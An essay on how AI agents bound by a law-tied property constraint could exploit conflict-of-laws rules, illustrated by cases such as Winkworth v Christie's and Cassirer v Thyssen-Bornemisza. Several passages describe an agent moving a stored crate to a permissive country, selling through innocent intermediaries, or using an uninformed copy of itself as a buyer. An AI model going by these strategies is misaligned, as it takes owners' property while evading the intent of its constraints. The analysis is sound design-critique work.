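# Jurisdiction shopping and choice-of-law arbitrage under a property constraint tied to law

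## What a property constraint tied to law says, and what it leaves open

Jurisdiction shopping means choosing or changing a court, or a fact that decides which country's law applies, to get a favourable result. Choice-of-law arbitrage means gaining from the difference between two legal systems by changing which one applies. People have done both since long before computers, for example by registering ships under foreign flags, incorporating companies in places where they do no business, and carrying goods over a border before selling them.

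Jurisdiction shopping and choice-of-law arbitrage matter for AI design because some researchers want to bind AI agents (systems that pursue goals through a computer with little supervision) to human law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, *Fordham Law Review*, 2025) argues that agents should serve the people they work for, but only within the bounds of the law. Applying this idea to ownership gives a property constraint tied to law. The agent must not take, use or damage what belongs to others, and a legal system decides what belongs to whom.

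A property constraint tied to law is appealing because nobody has to write a theory of ownership for the machine. Statutes and cases already deal with finders, borrowers, heirs and bankrupts. A workshop report by O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, lists the advantages of law over morality as a source of limits: democratic legislatures give law legitimacy, it comes from a small set of authoritative texts, it is more precise, and courts can settle disagreements about it. The last three hold best inside one country, because each legal system has its own authoritative texts, and these differ on who owns what.

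### Forum, governing law and connecting factor

Conflict of laws, also called private international law, is the field of law that covers disputes with ties to more than one country. It separates the question of which court will hear a case from the question of which country's rules that court will use to decide it. The court is called the forum, and the rules are called the governing law.

Courts often apply the law of another jurisdiction. A French judge may apply Japanese law to decide who owns a painting. Similarly, US federal courts apply state law in suits between citizens of different states. If the state's courts have left a point unclear, the federal judge predicts how the state's highest court would rule.

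A choice-of-law rule determines which jurisdiction's law a court applies. For physical things, the usual rule is the lex situs, the law of the place where the thing is. The fact that determines which law applies is called the connecting factor, such as the location of a thing, the place of a company's registration, or the last home of someone who has died.

Before a court can choose a rule, it must decide what kind of issue it faces, a step called characterisation. If a dying man hands a friend the key to a box of gold coins, and his niece is his heir, the court might treat the friend's claim as a matter of property or of succession. The law of the place where the coins are governs a property claim, but the law of the man's last home may govern a succession claim, so the
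classification can change the governing law even if the coins never move. Someone who plans ahead can aim for the classification they want, for instance by buying the company that owns a painting rather than the painting itself.

Courts in different countries also use different choice-of-law rules and define the legal categories differently, so the governing law for the same facts can depend on which court hears the case. When their own rules select a foreign country's law, some courts apply that country's choice-of-law rules too, which may refer them back to their own law (lawyers call this renvoi).

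### The constraint in notation

Let Permitted(a, x, L) mean that act a on thing x violates no property right under law L. Let f stand for the facts: where x lies, where the agent's company has its registration, what a contract says about law. A choice-of-law rule s takes those facts and returns a legal system, s(f). The constraint is then:

Do a to x only if Permitted(a, x, s(f)).

The formula does not fix f. Suppose the agent can change f to any alternative f′ in a set R, at cost c(f′). Then an act is open to the agent if Permitted(a, x, s(f′)) is true for any f′ in R. If the act is worth v, the agent's best payoff from it is v minus the smallest such c(f′), and a purely self-interested agent makes the change whenever that payoff is positive and no other option has a higher one. The agent is therefore limited only by the most permissive law it can reach, and the constraint reduces its payoff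 only by the cost of reaching that law.

If anything, "most permissive law" understates the problem, because legal systems can't be consistently ranked from strict to lax. One country may be generous to finders and hard on borrowers, while another does the opposite. An agent that can choose a different country's law for each act can follow the first country's rule when it finds something and the second's when it borrows, which gives it more freedom than either country gives anyone.

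The only real limit on changing the facts to bring in a different law is that the constraint applies to that act too. If Ann's painting hangs in her house, carrying it to the border is theft under the law of the place where it hangs, so the constraint forbids the agent from taking it. This limit doesn't help when the agent already holds the thing lawfully, as a carrier, a borrower or a warehouse does, or when the connecting factor is something of the agent's own, such as its company's registration.

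A worked example shows how much is at stake. The agent runs warehouses and stores a crate for Ann, who has agreed that it may shift the crate between sites. The crate is worth 100 to the agent. Law A, where the crate now lies, gives it to Ann. Law B does not. Moving the crate from A to B costs 5, and the choice-of-law rule looks only at where the crate lies when the agent acts. (Real legal systems are usually more careful. Ownership normally survives a border crossing, and some further event, such as a sale, has to happen on the other side.)

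If the agent keeps the crate for itself in A, it breaks the constraint. If it hands the crate back, it gets nothing. If it ships the crate to B and keeps it there, it gets 95 without breaking any rule, so the constraint reduces its payoff by 5 rather than by the 100 it would lose by handing the crate back.

Ann's position changes just as much. Say the crate is worth 120 to her. Under law A alone she would keep it, since the agent would never offer more than 100. If the agent can ship the crate to B and does so, it gains 95 and she loses 120, leaving them 25 worse off together. If they bargain first, she can avoid the loss, but only by paying the agent between 95 and 120 to leave her own crate alone. If she were willing to sell, the agent would offer her no more than 5, because above that price shipping is cheaper.

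The cost of changing the connecting factor does not have to grow with the value of what the agent takes. Shipping costs rise with every crate, but changing a company's registration is a one-time expense. If registration were the connecting factor and changing it cost 5, the agent could bring a thousand such crates, worth 100,000 to it, under law B for the same 5.

### Four readings of "the law recognizes"

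An instruction to respect "whatever property the law recognizes" does not contain the rule s, so a designer has to supply it or choose something else. The phrase has at least four readings, and the table applies each to Ann's crate.

| A right counts if it exists under | The agent may act if | Agent's best payoff without Ann's consent |
|---|---|---|
| some legal system | every law permits the act | 0 |
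| every legal system | at least one law permits the act | 100 |
| the forum's own law | the law of the court hearing the case permits it | 0 if the court sits in A, 100 if it sits in B |
| the law that a choice-of-law rule picks | s(f) permits it | 95 |

The quantifiers flip between the first column and the second, so respecting property that *some* legal system recognizes is the strictest reading. One country's recognition is enough to protect a thing, and moving the crate achieves nothing. But this reading has a serious weakness, since it also protects conflicting and excessive claims. If A gives a thing to Ann and B gives it to Bob, the agent needs consent from both. If a government declared itself owner of every patent, ship or data centre on earth, the agent would have to respect the claim.

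Respecting only the property rights that every legal system recognizes has the opposite fault, because one legal system that doesn't recognize a right removes its protection everywhere. The agent doesn't even have to ship the goods there. All countries may protect a small core of property, but they differ on details such as how long an owner has to reclaim a thing and what a good-faith buyer gets.

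If the phrase means the forum's law, the agent would have to guess where Ann will sue, because there is no lawsuit, and so no forum, when it acts. Ann usually gets to choose the court, though the agent can narrow her options with a contract clause naming a court or by keeping nothing worth seizing in A.

The reading with a choice-of-law rule comes closest to what lawyers do, and it gives sensible answers for most ordinary transactions. It is also the reading under which shipping the crate works. Each court has its own choice-of-law rule, so the function s depends on the forum as well as the facts, and the agent can try to change either.

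### Breaking the law, rewriting it and switching it

"Getting round the law" can mean three things. An agent that keeps the crate in A breaks the law, because it acts even though Permitted(a, x, A) is false. An agent that persuades A's parliament to weaken the rights of people who store goods changes the law so that A permits the act. An agent that ships the crate to B changes f without changing either country's laws.

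The constraint blocks only the first. Rewriting the law at least presents some obstacles. The agent must win over legislators, Ann can object, and the new rule applies to everyone in A, including the agent when its own goods are in someone else's warehouse. Switching to another jurisdiction's law needs nobody's agreement. Ann may find out afterwards, and A's parliament may go on believing that its rule protects her.

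O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) come near this distinction when they discuss how an agent should work out what the law requires. One option is for the agent to predict how a court would rule. In making that prediction, the agent may not assume that it will influence the court by bribing or intimidating judges, hiding evidence, committing perjury or obtaining a presidential pardon, because such methods sway the outcome without bearing on whether the conduct is actually legal. That reasoning seems right, but it does not apply to moving the crate, which *does* bear on whether keeping it is legal. This is why the move is worth 95.

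### The nearest unblocked strategy

Alignment researchers call this pattern "nearest unblocked strategy", which is also the title of an article about it on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment. If a system ranks option X highest and its designers add a penalty meant to exclude X, the system may next choose X′, the option most like X that does not trigger the penalty.

The article's running example is a system told to make people happy. It plans to give them heroin, and the programmers penalise that. It turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that isn't on any list. After a broader ban, it considers building a separate machine to administer the heroin, then paying humans to do it, then running an advertising campaign to get people to take heroin voluntarily. Each patch works until the system becomes capable enough to notice another option.

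This does not require malice. According to an earlier wording preserved on the forum LessWrong, the system has no hidden wish for the forbidden thing. Blocking its highest-ranked option moves a close neighbour to the top, and that neighbour is likely to rank highly for the same reasons. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* says the banned behaviour was probably high-value by the system's own measure.

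According to Arbital, we should expect the pattern when the system searches for whatever leads to its goal, the designers have no exact specification of what they value, and the domain, like the real world and unlike noughts and crosses, is too rich for anyone to list all the acts similar to a banned one. The article also cites people who respond to a new prohibition by adopting a nearly identical practice that barely complies with its wording.

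Ann's crate fits this pattern. Keeping it in A is X, the constraint is the penalty, and keeping it in B is X′. In one respect the case is worse than the heroin story, where the system has to discover each gap. Here the connecting factor is the single fact to change, and legal textbooks explain it. Patching the gap is also up to legislators and judges in many countries, some of whom may want the business, rather than the agent's designers.

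One commenter on the Arbital page doubts that the problem will matter much, because sensible people will not build systems that maximise one thing subject to an ad hoc list of exclusions. He thinks such a design "looks totally doomed". The objection has some force against the heroin example but less against a law-indexed constraint, because an agent that pursues its principal's aims and refuses illegal means roughly fits his description, and serious people are proposing it. The extent of the danger depends on the agent's attitude to the law. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to be strongly motivated to obey it, and they worry about distinguishing a good-faith effort to follow a reasonable interpretation from a mere rationalization. An agent with that motivation might still ship the crate, though, because it would need no rationalization under law B.

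That may not be a failure. Firms move goods and offices between countries every day for routine reasons, and a rule against ever changing f would stop ordinary trade. An agent that obeys B's law in B is law-abiding in the plain sense, so the constraint has worked if the designer wanted legality, though not if the designer wanted Ann to keep her crate. I think Ann is the stronger party in principle, if not in fact, because the argument from democratic legitimacy favours her. She could vote for the legislature that protected her ownership but not for the one that ended it.

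 The argument is not decisive, since the same holds for any traveller whose luggage comes under foreign law.

### What current proposals say about whose law

The 2025 article by O'Keefe and colleagues ends with a research agenda of ten questions. The second is which laws an agent should have to follow, and the article discusses this in terms of importance, ranking the Constitution and laws against murder above laws against jaywalking. None of the ten is about which jurisdiction's law the agent should follow. This may be because the article's examples concern the American president, federal judges and government departments. It is mostly obvious which jurisdiction's law applies to an agent working inside one government, but much less obvious for a private agent that trades across borders.

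The report on the later workshop, by O'Keefe and colleagues, does not include choice of law among its themes either. It mentions differences between jurisdictions as a limit on tests of legal skill. It also suggests that agents might judge legality by predicting what "some court(s)" will do, but it does not specify which courts.

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, consider which jurisdiction's law should apply to an AI system. The candidates are the places where the system operates, where its servers are located, where its developer, deployer or user is located, and where the people its actions affect are located. They do not choose among these. They say that established conflict-of-laws principles should determine the jurisdiction, and they leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users have the authority to decide.

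The candidates differ in how easily an agent or its operator could change them. Moving a computation to another data centre may take minutes. Setting up a new deploying company takes longer but is routine. The developer's location is harder to change, though it may have nothing to do with the crate. The agent has least power over Ann's location, but if the affected person's location decided the law, an act that affects people in twenty countries would fall under twenty laws.

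Kolt and colleagues suggest that systems could use live location data, information about the user or deployer, and agreements that stipulate a jurisdiction to identify which jurisdiction applies. They also call for tests of whether systems do this accurately. Such tests would detect an agent that applies the wrong law by mistake, but not the warehouse agent, which ships the crate to B and then correctly reports that law B applies.

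Developers' own documents are no more specific. *Claude's constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, is Anthropic's counterpart to a rulebook and sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Kolt and colleagues note that the original version took some of its principles from outside documents of a legal kind, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and that the revised version does not. An international declaration reads the same in A and B, but it is far too general to determine who owns a crate.

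OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) has a section on complying with applicable laws, which OpenAI can override but developers and users cannot. The section tells the model to follow local law in local deployments, and adds that legal limits may depend on context, such as "the jurisdictions where the developer and user are located". The list is open-ended, but both examples are on the agent's side of the transaction, and neither is the location of the property or its owner. If the developer and user are both in B while Ann and her crate are in A, those two factors point to law B even though nobody has shipped the crate there.

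The same document has a stricter rule for intellectual property. The model must respect creators' intellectual property rights, and not even a system message from OpenAI can override this instruction. The rule doesn't specify a country. Its first example is a request for the lyrics of a song "not in the public domain", but copyright terms differ between countries, so a song can be free to copy in one and protected in another.

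## Moving goods: title and the law of the place

Physical goods are the easiest test for a constraint that refers to the law without naming a country, because courts in many countries agree that the law of the place where a thing is, the lex situs, decides who owns it. If Ann's crate were moved to country B, a real court would find that she had lost ownership only if an event there, such as a sale, had ended it.

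### How the rule works

Once a court has characterised a dispute as one about title (legal ownership) to a movable object, it identifies the event that one side relies on, such as a sale, a delivery or the end of a long period of possession. It then applies the law of the country where the object was at that moment to decide whether title passed.

In *Iran v Berend*, the English judge Eady (2007) applied the rule to a limestone carving from the ancient Persian city of Persepolis. Both sides agreed that Iran had owned the carving just before it left the country. Denyse Berend bought it at a New York auction in October 1974, took delivery in Paris that November, and kept it in her living room for thirty years. In 2005 she sent it to Christie's in London, and Iran obtained an injunction the day before the sale.

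Berend relied on the delivery in Paris, so French law decided whether she became the owner. Under French law, someone who takes possession of a movable in good faith gets title at once, and Iran had conceded her good faith. Iran therefore lost the carving under French law, even though the carving was in London and the case was before an English court.

Iran had asked the court to apply France's choice-of-law rules too (renvoi), arguing that a French judge would send a dispute about a national treasure to Iranian law. Eady refused to use renvoi for movables, partly to preserve certainty, and thought a French judge was highly unlikely to have done what Iran suggested. The High Court took the same view of renvoi in *Blue Sky One v Mahan Air* (2010). According to New Law Journal's *Conflict of laws* (2010), the court thought that deciding case by case whether to use renvoi would create too much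 uncertainty for commerce. Excluding renvoi makes the English rule easier to predict, and so easier to plan around.

The rule can be put in notation. Let Oₙ be the owner after the nth event eₙ, and let pₙ be the place where the object was when that event happened. Then:

Oₙ = T(Oₙ₋₁, eₙ, L(pₙ)),

where L(pₙ) is the law of that place and T gives the owner that this law produces. Journeys between events do not appear in the formula, and neither does the object's location at the time of the trial. Each calculation starts from the owner that the last one produced. That is why a title gained abroad survives when the goods come home: nothing has happened there to take it away. A later event at home could still do so, if the home country's law gave it that effect.

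Rowe (1980), in *Stolen Property in the Conflict of Laws*, recounts *Todd v Armour* (1882), a Scottish case about a horse stolen in Ireland. An innocent buyer bought the horse there in "market overt", an open market where such buyers got good title, then took it to Scotland and resold it. The original owner sued in Scotland because under Scottish law theft leaves a permanent defect in the title. The claim failed because the first buyer had become the owner before Scottish law applied to the horse, and he passed that ownership on.

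### Cammell v Sewell and the reasons for the rule

English courts trace the rule to *Cammell v Sewell* (1860), although Rowe finds authority for it as early as 1801. A ship carrying timber ran aground off Norway. Its master had the timber auctioned, as Norwegian law allowed, and Clausen, an innocent buyer, bought it. The cargo's English insurers tried to undo the auction. According to Quimbee's case summary *Cammell v. Sewell*, they first went to a Norwegian court, which upheld the sale. When the timber reached buyers in London, the insurers sued again.

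English law gave a ship's master no such power to sell the cargo. The insurers lost anyway, because the sale was valid in Norway, where the timber was. The court adopted a lower-court judge's rule that if a transfer is binding under the law of the place where the goods are, "that disposition is binding everywhere". One judge, Byles, dissented because he thought the Norwegian rule was repugnant to the general maritime law of the world.

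The main reason for the rule is to give buyers certainty. People who know nothing of a thing's history may deal with it, and the one law they can all be expected to check is the law of the place where they find it. A buyer in Oslo cannot research the law of every country the timber might have come from.

Another reason to apply local law is that the local state controls the goods. Its police and courts can seize them, so a foreign judgment that ignores local law may achieve nothing. This argument is weaker for movables than for land, because movables can leave the state, and Eady gave it no weight in Berend's case. The judges in *Cammell* also considered reciprocity. A foreigner might find the English market overt rule harsh, but an English court would still expect foreign courts to respect titles gained under it.

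These reasons do little for an owner whose goods are moved without permission. The buyer in Oslo gets certainty because the London owner's rights depend on the law of whatever place the goods happen to reach.

### Winkworth v Christie's

An English court considered a nearly pure form of that problem in *Winkworth v Christie's* (1979). Thieves in England stole a collection of Japanese works of art from William Winkworth, who lived there. Someone took the works to Italy and sold them to an Italian collector, Paolo Dal Pozzo D'Annone, who later sent them to Christie's in London for auction. Nicolazzi, Chechi and Renold (2014), in *Case Japanese Netsuke Collection*, describe the works as netsuke, miniature Japanese sculptures, and say that Winkworth recognised them in the sale catalogue in July 1977.

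Christie's had already sold some pieces. It promised to hold the proceeds and the rest of the collection, and Winkworth sued both Christie's and D'Annone.

If all this had happened in England, Winkworth would have won. English law follows the maxim *nemo dat quod non habet*, "nobody can give what they do not have". A thief has no title to pass on, and neither does anyone who buys from the thief, however innocently. With a few narrow exceptions, the original owner therefore keeps title.

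By D'Annone's account of Italian law, which nobody challenged at this stage, a buyer of movables gets good title despite any defect in the seller's title if he takes delivery in good faith, the paperwork is of the usual kind for such a sale, and he does not know that the goods have an unlawful origin. D'Annone said he met all three conditions.

The judge, Slade, had to decide only the preliminary question of whether English or Italian law determined title. Winkworth accepted the general rule but tried to avoid it in two ways. He first asked the court to treat the works as if they had remained in England, since the theft, the owner, the auction and the lawsuit were all English. Slade answered that a fictional location would create "intolerable uncertainty".

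Winkworth then proposed a new exception, on policy grounds, for goods stolen in country A, sold in country B without the owner's knowledge, and then voluntarily returned to A. He pointed out that he had done nothing to connect the works with Italy. The older cases were against him, because in *Cammell* too the goods had reached the foreign country without the owner's consent. Slade saw some merit only in the argument that an English court may protect a title that English law recognises, but he did not think it was enough, so Italian law applied.

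Slade did recognise exceptions to the lex situs. As Rowe lists them, another law may apply when:

- the goods are in transit and their location is unknown or a matter of chance;
- the buyer did not act in good faith;
- a statute of the forum obliges its courts to apply their own law;
- the dispute concerns a general transfer of someone's property on bankruptcy or death;
- the foreign rule is so unjust that the court refuses to apply it on public policy grounds.

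Nicolazzi and colleagues slightly overstate the outcome when they record it as a refusal of Winkworth's claim. Slade had not decided whether D'Annone acted in good faith, and he left open the possibility that an Italian court would itself apply English law, an argument *Berend* later rejected. But he had decided which country's law governed the case, and if D'Annone's account was true, Winkworth had lost title to his collection.

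Nicolazzi and colleagues object that a strict lex situs rule encourages the black market, especially where local law protects buyers of stolen goods. The worry is plausible, but *Winkworth* is weak evidence for it, because nothing in the agreed facts shows that anyone took the works to Italy to take advantage of its law. The rule does not always favour buyers. In another case they discuss, a thief stole two Dürer portraits in Germany, and Elicofon bought them in New York. The court again applied the law of the place of sale, New York, and Elicofon had to give up the portraits.

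### What an agent could do with the rule

Suppose an agent under the constraint is storing Ann's crate. It pays 5 to move the crate to a country with Italy's rule and sells it to an unsuspecting buyer for 100. The buyer becomes the owner, and Ann cannot get the crate back from him. The agent has made 95, as in the earlier example. But this time the crate still belonged to Ann when the agent sold it, and the rule that protects the buyer gave the agent no right to sell.

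A constraint that only forbids keeping other people's goods does not block this plan, because by the end the agent holds only money. The designer has to block it by writing the rule to cover selling as well as taking and keeping.

*Cammell* is more worrying than *Winkworth* here because the ship's master held the timber lawfully, much as the agent holds Ann's crate, and Norwegian law gave him the power to sell it. An agent that chose its ports could look for a country with a similarly generous rule on what carriers and warehouses may sell. The master reached Norway by accident, and a court might be less sympathetic to someone who went there on purpose. But Rowe says that, under the cases, it matters only whether the goods were there, not how they arrived.

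An agent that knows someone else stole the goods it wants cannot be a good-faith purchaser, so it gets no title by buying them from the thief in Italy. The reasoning in *Todd v Armour* suggests that an uninformed intermediary could solve this. If an innocent collector buys the goods in Italy and becomes their owner, the agent can then buy them from the collector. The agent's knowledge of the theft should not matter, because the agent takes the title the collector already has.

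An agent that buys the goods from the innocent collector can expect little profit. Suppose the goods are worth 100 with clean title, and a thief would accept 20 from a buyer who knows they are stolen. The collector believes the title is clean, so he pays the thief about 100 and will want about 100 when he sells. The thief keeps the difference. To get a share of it, the agent would have to take part in the first sale, which the constraint forbids. The second purchase is mainly useful to an agent that wants the object itself, perhaps because the original owner refused to sell.

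Using a sham intermediary is more profitable. An AI agent could have another copy of itself, which has not seen the evidence of theft, pay the thief 20. None of these cases involves such an arrangement, but a court would probably ask what the person or company behind both copies knew. A constraint that checked only what the purchasing copy knew would miss the arrangement.

The other way an owner may lose a claim is through the passage of time. Legal systems limit how long an owner has to sue (limitation), and some also give title to a person who has possessed a thing for long enough (prescription). The table compares the English position in *Kurtha v Marks* with the Italian rule in *Winkworth* and the French code that Eady applied in 2007.

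| Law | Innocent buyer of stolen goods | Holder who knows of the theft |
|---|---|---|
| England | No title from the purchase, but the owner has only six years from it to sue | Time never runs for the thief or for anyone whose possession is related to the theft |
| Italy | Title at once, if the paperwork is in order | No title from the purchase |
| France | Title on taking possession, though the owner can reclaim stolen goods for three years after the theft | Safe from a claim after thirty years of open possession |

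In England the buyer must also prove good faith, because the court presumes that any dealing in goods after their theft is related to the theft. The French thirty-year rule is the only one in the table that plainly helps a knowing holder. Open possession does not require much. Eady rejected the suggestion that Berend should have exhibited the carving or published articles about it.

Thirty years is a long wait for most people. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a sale for 100 after thirty years is worth about 23 today, compared with about 75 for a sale after six. A patient software agent might discount the future less heavily, or not at all. But the wait is still a problem under the constraint, because the agent would be keeping someone else's property for the whole period before it gained any right to it. It could more easily buy from a holder whose waiting period had already ended,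 but it would then be relying on an intermediary again.

So an agent that honestly applies the constraint to each of its acts cannot clean a stolen object's title by itself, unless local law gives it a power of sale like the Norwegian master's. But it can take advantage of a title that other people have already cleaned. A designer who wants to protect the original owner would need the agent to check both who owns the object today and how that person came to own it.

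### The American alternative

Many American courts no longer rely on location alone. They ask what each state's rule is for and whether that state has a real interest in applying it to the facts.

*Bakalar v. Vavra* (2010) shows the difference. The case concerned a drawing by Egon Schiele that had belonged to Fritz Grünbaum, a Viennese cabaret performer who died in the Dachau concentration camp. A Swiss gallery bought it in 1956 and sold it to a New York gallery within months. David Bakalar bought it in New York in 1963. The trial court applied Swiss law, which is more favorable to good-faith buyers, because the Swiss sale was the relevant transfer under the traditional rule.

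The federal appeals court in New York disagreed. Switzerland had little interest in a drawing that had merely passed through, it held, while New York had a strong interest in not becoming a market for stolen goods. New York law therefore applied, and under it a thief cannot pass good title. (Grünbaum's heirs lost in the end all the same, because the courts held that the family had waited too long to claim.)

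This approach makes a brief stop in a convenient country much less useful, because an agent would have to change several facts, including some it doesn't control, such as where the owner lives. But nobody, including the agent, can be sure in advance which law will apply, and it is hard for an agent to obey a constraint it cannot interpret.

An object's location may also matter less if a court has power over the person who controls it. In 2026 a New York judge ordered the art dealer David Nahmad to return a Modigliani to the estate of Oscar Stettiner, a Jewish dealer who had fled Paris in 1939. Nahmad's holding company had stored the painting in Switzerland since buying it in 1996, and he said he had bought it in good faith. *Justice after 80 years*, in the Financial Express, does not report how the judge chose the governing law, so the case is better evidence of a court's power over people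 than of how it weighs states' interests.

### Cassirer v Thyssen-Bornemisza

The longest test of the American approach concerns a Paris street scene by Camille Pissarro. In 1939 Lilly Cassirer Neubauer, a Jewish woman in Berlin, had to sell it to the Nazis for 900 Reichsmarks to get an exit visa, and she never received the money. The painting later reached the United States, where a Beverly Hills gallery sold it in 1951 and Baron Thyssen-Bornemisza, a Swiss collector, bought it from a New York gallery in 1976. In 1993 he sold his collection to a Spanish state-controlled foundation, which shows the painting in its Madrid museum.

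Neubauer's grandson Claude Cassirer, who lived in California, learned in 2000 that the painting was in Madrid and sued in Los Angeles in 2005. The case had produced eight published appeal rulings by the time Wilson Elser's *Twenty Year Legal Battle Over Nazi Looted Pissarro Painting Continues* appeared in 2022.

In 2022 the US Supreme Court decided only that a federal court hearing a claim like this against a foreign state's museum must use the choice-of-law rules of the state where the court sits, here California, rather than a separate federal rule. It sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether California's property law applied and who owned the painting.

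California uses a version of the interest test. In a true conflict between two states' laws, its courts ask which state's interests would suffer more if its law were not applied. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found a true conflict in January 2024, according to Severson & Werson's summary, *Cassirer v. Thyssen-Bornemisza Collection Foundation*. Under Spanish law the holder of stolen art can gain title through the passage of time, while under California law a thief can never pass good title. The judges chose Spanish law, and the museum won.

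Press accounts differ on how long someone must possess an object to gain title under Spanish law. *Madrid museum can keep Nazi-looted art, US appeals court rules* (Ulea, 2024) gives six years of uninterrupted possession. *Challenges mounting to US laws enacted to aid recovery of Nazi-looted art* (Lufkin, 2026) gives more than three years without actual knowledge of the theft. Spain's Civil Code has both periods, three years for possession in good faith and six for possession without it, and both had passed by the time Cassirer found the painting. Judge Consuelo Callahan agreed with the result as a matter of law but wrote that it went against her "moral compass", according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit Court rejects Jewish family's claim to painting* (2024).

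The ruling shows a limit of interest analysis. Interest analysis can stop a seller from exploiting a quick trip through Switzerland, but it didn't protect the family once the painting had spent years in a Spanish museum. A longer stay strengthens the case for applying the new location's law, and an agent with enough time could arrange such a stay.

California's legislature then changed the rule with AB 2867, a 2024 statute that requires courts to apply California law when a California resident sues over art or other personal property taken during the Holocaust or other political persecutions (*Governor Newsom Signs Holocaust Art Bill*, Transnational Litigation Blog). The choice of law in these cases now depends on the claimant's residence and the kind of theft, neither of which a holder can change by moving the painting.

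In March 2025 the US Supreme Court set aside the museum's victory in *Cassirer v. Thyssen-Bornemisza Collection Foundation* (2025) and told the appeals court to reconsider the case in light of the statute. The appeals court sent the case back to the trial court the next month. In April 2026 Congress created a second obstacle for the museum by amending the federal act on art lost in the Holocaust. Holders can no longer use the passage of time as a defense against claims the act covers, and Lufkin reports that the amendment explicitly bars acquisitive prescription, the doctrine on which the museum had won.

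Both sides have asked for judgment without a trial, and the museum's foundation is challenging the new statutes. On 19 October 2026 the judge, John Walter, said he would decide on the written briefs. Infobae's *El litigio por el Pissarro del Thyssen robado por los nazis* (2026) reports that he cancelled the hearing set for 26 October. At the end of the month the parties were still waiting for his decision.

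The statute also gives owners a reason to shop for a court. Coopersmith, Rastegarpour and Grumbley (2026), in *Art and Cultural Property Law 2026*, expect claimants to sue in California whenever they can plausibly establish jurisdiction there. That may be an acceptable consequence of returning looted art, but the statute doesn't help someone like Winkworth, whose collection ordinary thieves stole.

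A win for the family would not by itself bring the painting to California. It hangs in Madrid, in a museum the Spanish state controls, and Spain's government has filed reports with the American court supporting the museum's ownership, according to Economía Digital's *El Gobierno defiende al Thyssen y dice que la ley de arte* (2026).

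## Assets with no fixed place: shares, digital tokens and copyright works

Ann's crate has to move before a new law can apply to it. A share in a company, a bitcoin and the copyright in a photograph have no physical location, so lawyers either assign them one or use some other connecting factor. The governing law can then depend on a company's registration, a clause in a contract or the address of a data centre, and some of these cost almost nothing to choose.

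### Shares and the Maxwell fraud

The leading English case on the location of shares is *Macmillan Inc v Bishopsgate Investment Trust Plc and Others (No 3)*, which arose from the frauds of the publisher Robert Maxwell. Maxwell controlled Macmillan, a Delaware company that owned most of Berlitz International, a New York company. Another Maxwell company, Bishopsgate, held 10.6 million Berlitz shares on trust for Macmillan, according to the journal note *Choice of Law Rule for Priority Disputes in Relation to Shares*. Without Macmillan's knowledge, Bishopsgate mortgaged the shares to three financial institutions to secure loans to Maxwell's private businesses.

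Macmillan sued to get the shares back. The parties argued the case largely on the assumption that the lenders would win under New York law, because they had no actual knowledge of the fraud. Under English law, Macmillan could at least argue that the lenders ought to have known about it. The trial took 117 court days and produced a 638-page judgment, as the Court of Appeal's *MCC Proceeds Inc v. Lehman Brothers International (Europe)* (1997) recounts. The trial judge, Millett, applied New York law and found for the lenders. Macmillan then appealed on the choice of law.

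Macmillan characterised its claim as restitution, arguing that the lenders had enriched themselves at its expense. The law of the place of enrichment governs such a claim, and that place was England. The lenders answered that the dispute was about who had the better title to the shares.

In 1995 the Court of Appeal agreed with the lenders. A court characterises the issue on which the parties disagree, however the claimant has labelled the claim, so a litigant cannot get a different law just by renaming it. Nobody doubted that the lenders had received something valuable. The parties disagreed about whether lending in good faith had given the lenders rights that overrode Macmillan's, which is a question of title.

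The judges then had to decide where a share is located. Staughton and Aldous chose the place where the company is incorporated, while Auld preferred the place where it keeps its share register. They did not need to resolve the disagreement because both places were in New York.

Under either answer, shares are harder to move than Ann's crate. A warehouse can ship a crate it is storing, but someone who merely holds shares for another person cannot change where the company was incorporated. Whoever sets up the company chooses that place, and the choice affects everyone who later owns a share.

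A trustee could still choose which shares to buy. The UK Supreme Court heard such a case in *Akers v Samba* (2017). A Saudi businessman, Al-Sanea, had declared that he held shares in Saudi banks on trust for a Cayman Islands company, and then transferred the shares to another bank, Samba, to pay his own debts. Samba argued that the company had no property right in the shares because they were located in Saudi Arabia, where the law does not recognise a beneficiary's separate ownership under a trust.

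Samba won on a different ground, so the argument did not decide the case. But an agent managing Ann's money on trust could use the same argument if it invested the money in shares governed by a law that gives her no ownership. It could later sell the shares for its own benefit and say it took nothing that was hers under that law. A trustee who did this would probably still owe Ann personal duties, but the property constraint would protect her only if the designer had counted such duties as property.

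### The Hague Securities Convention

Most investors do not appear on a company's share register. The register lists a central depository, the depository's books list a bank, and the bank's books list the investor. If each company's location determined which law applied, a lender that takes shares from twenty countries as security would have to check twenty laws.

HCCH's *Convention on the Law Applicable to Certain Rights in respect of Securities* (2006) replaces all of these with a single law. HCCH, the Hague Conference on Private International Law, is an intergovernmental body that drafts treaties in this field. The convention has been in force between the United States, Switzerland and Mauritius since 2017, but the EU and the UK have not joined.

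Under Article 4, the investor and its intermediary (the bank or broker that keeps its account) choose the law in their account agreement. That law decides what they owe each other and also whether one person's interest in the shares ranks ahead of another's. Under Article 6, courts must disregard where the company is incorporated, where its register is kept and where any share certificates are held. Every location that the judges discussed in the Berlitz case is therefore irrelevant where the convention applies.

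However, the parties can choose only a state where the intermediary has a qualifying office when they make the agreement. The office must be in the business of maintaining securities accounts, or an account number or bank code must identify it as maintaining them in that state. A building that only houses computers or a call centre does not qualify.

The reason for an office requirement is that a choice of property law also affects strangers, while a choice of law for an ordinary contract mostly affects the two firms that make it. If Bishopsgate had held the Berlitz shares in an account of this kind, Bishopsgate and its bank could have chosen the law that decided whether Macmillan lost them, and Macmillan would have had no say.

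The requirement limits such choices but doesn't remove them. The office doesn't have to be the one that handles the account, so a bank with qualifying offices in sixty countries can offer its customers sixty laws at no extra cost. An agent that set up its own small intermediary would have to open a working office in the country whose law it wanted. The rule therefore restricts newcomers and shell companies much more than large banks.

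If the agreement does not validly choose a law, Article 5 requires the court to apply the law of the place where the intermediary has the office through which the written agreement expressly says it contracted. If the agreement does not identify such an office, the court applies the law under which the intermediary was incorporated or, failing that, the law of its place of business.

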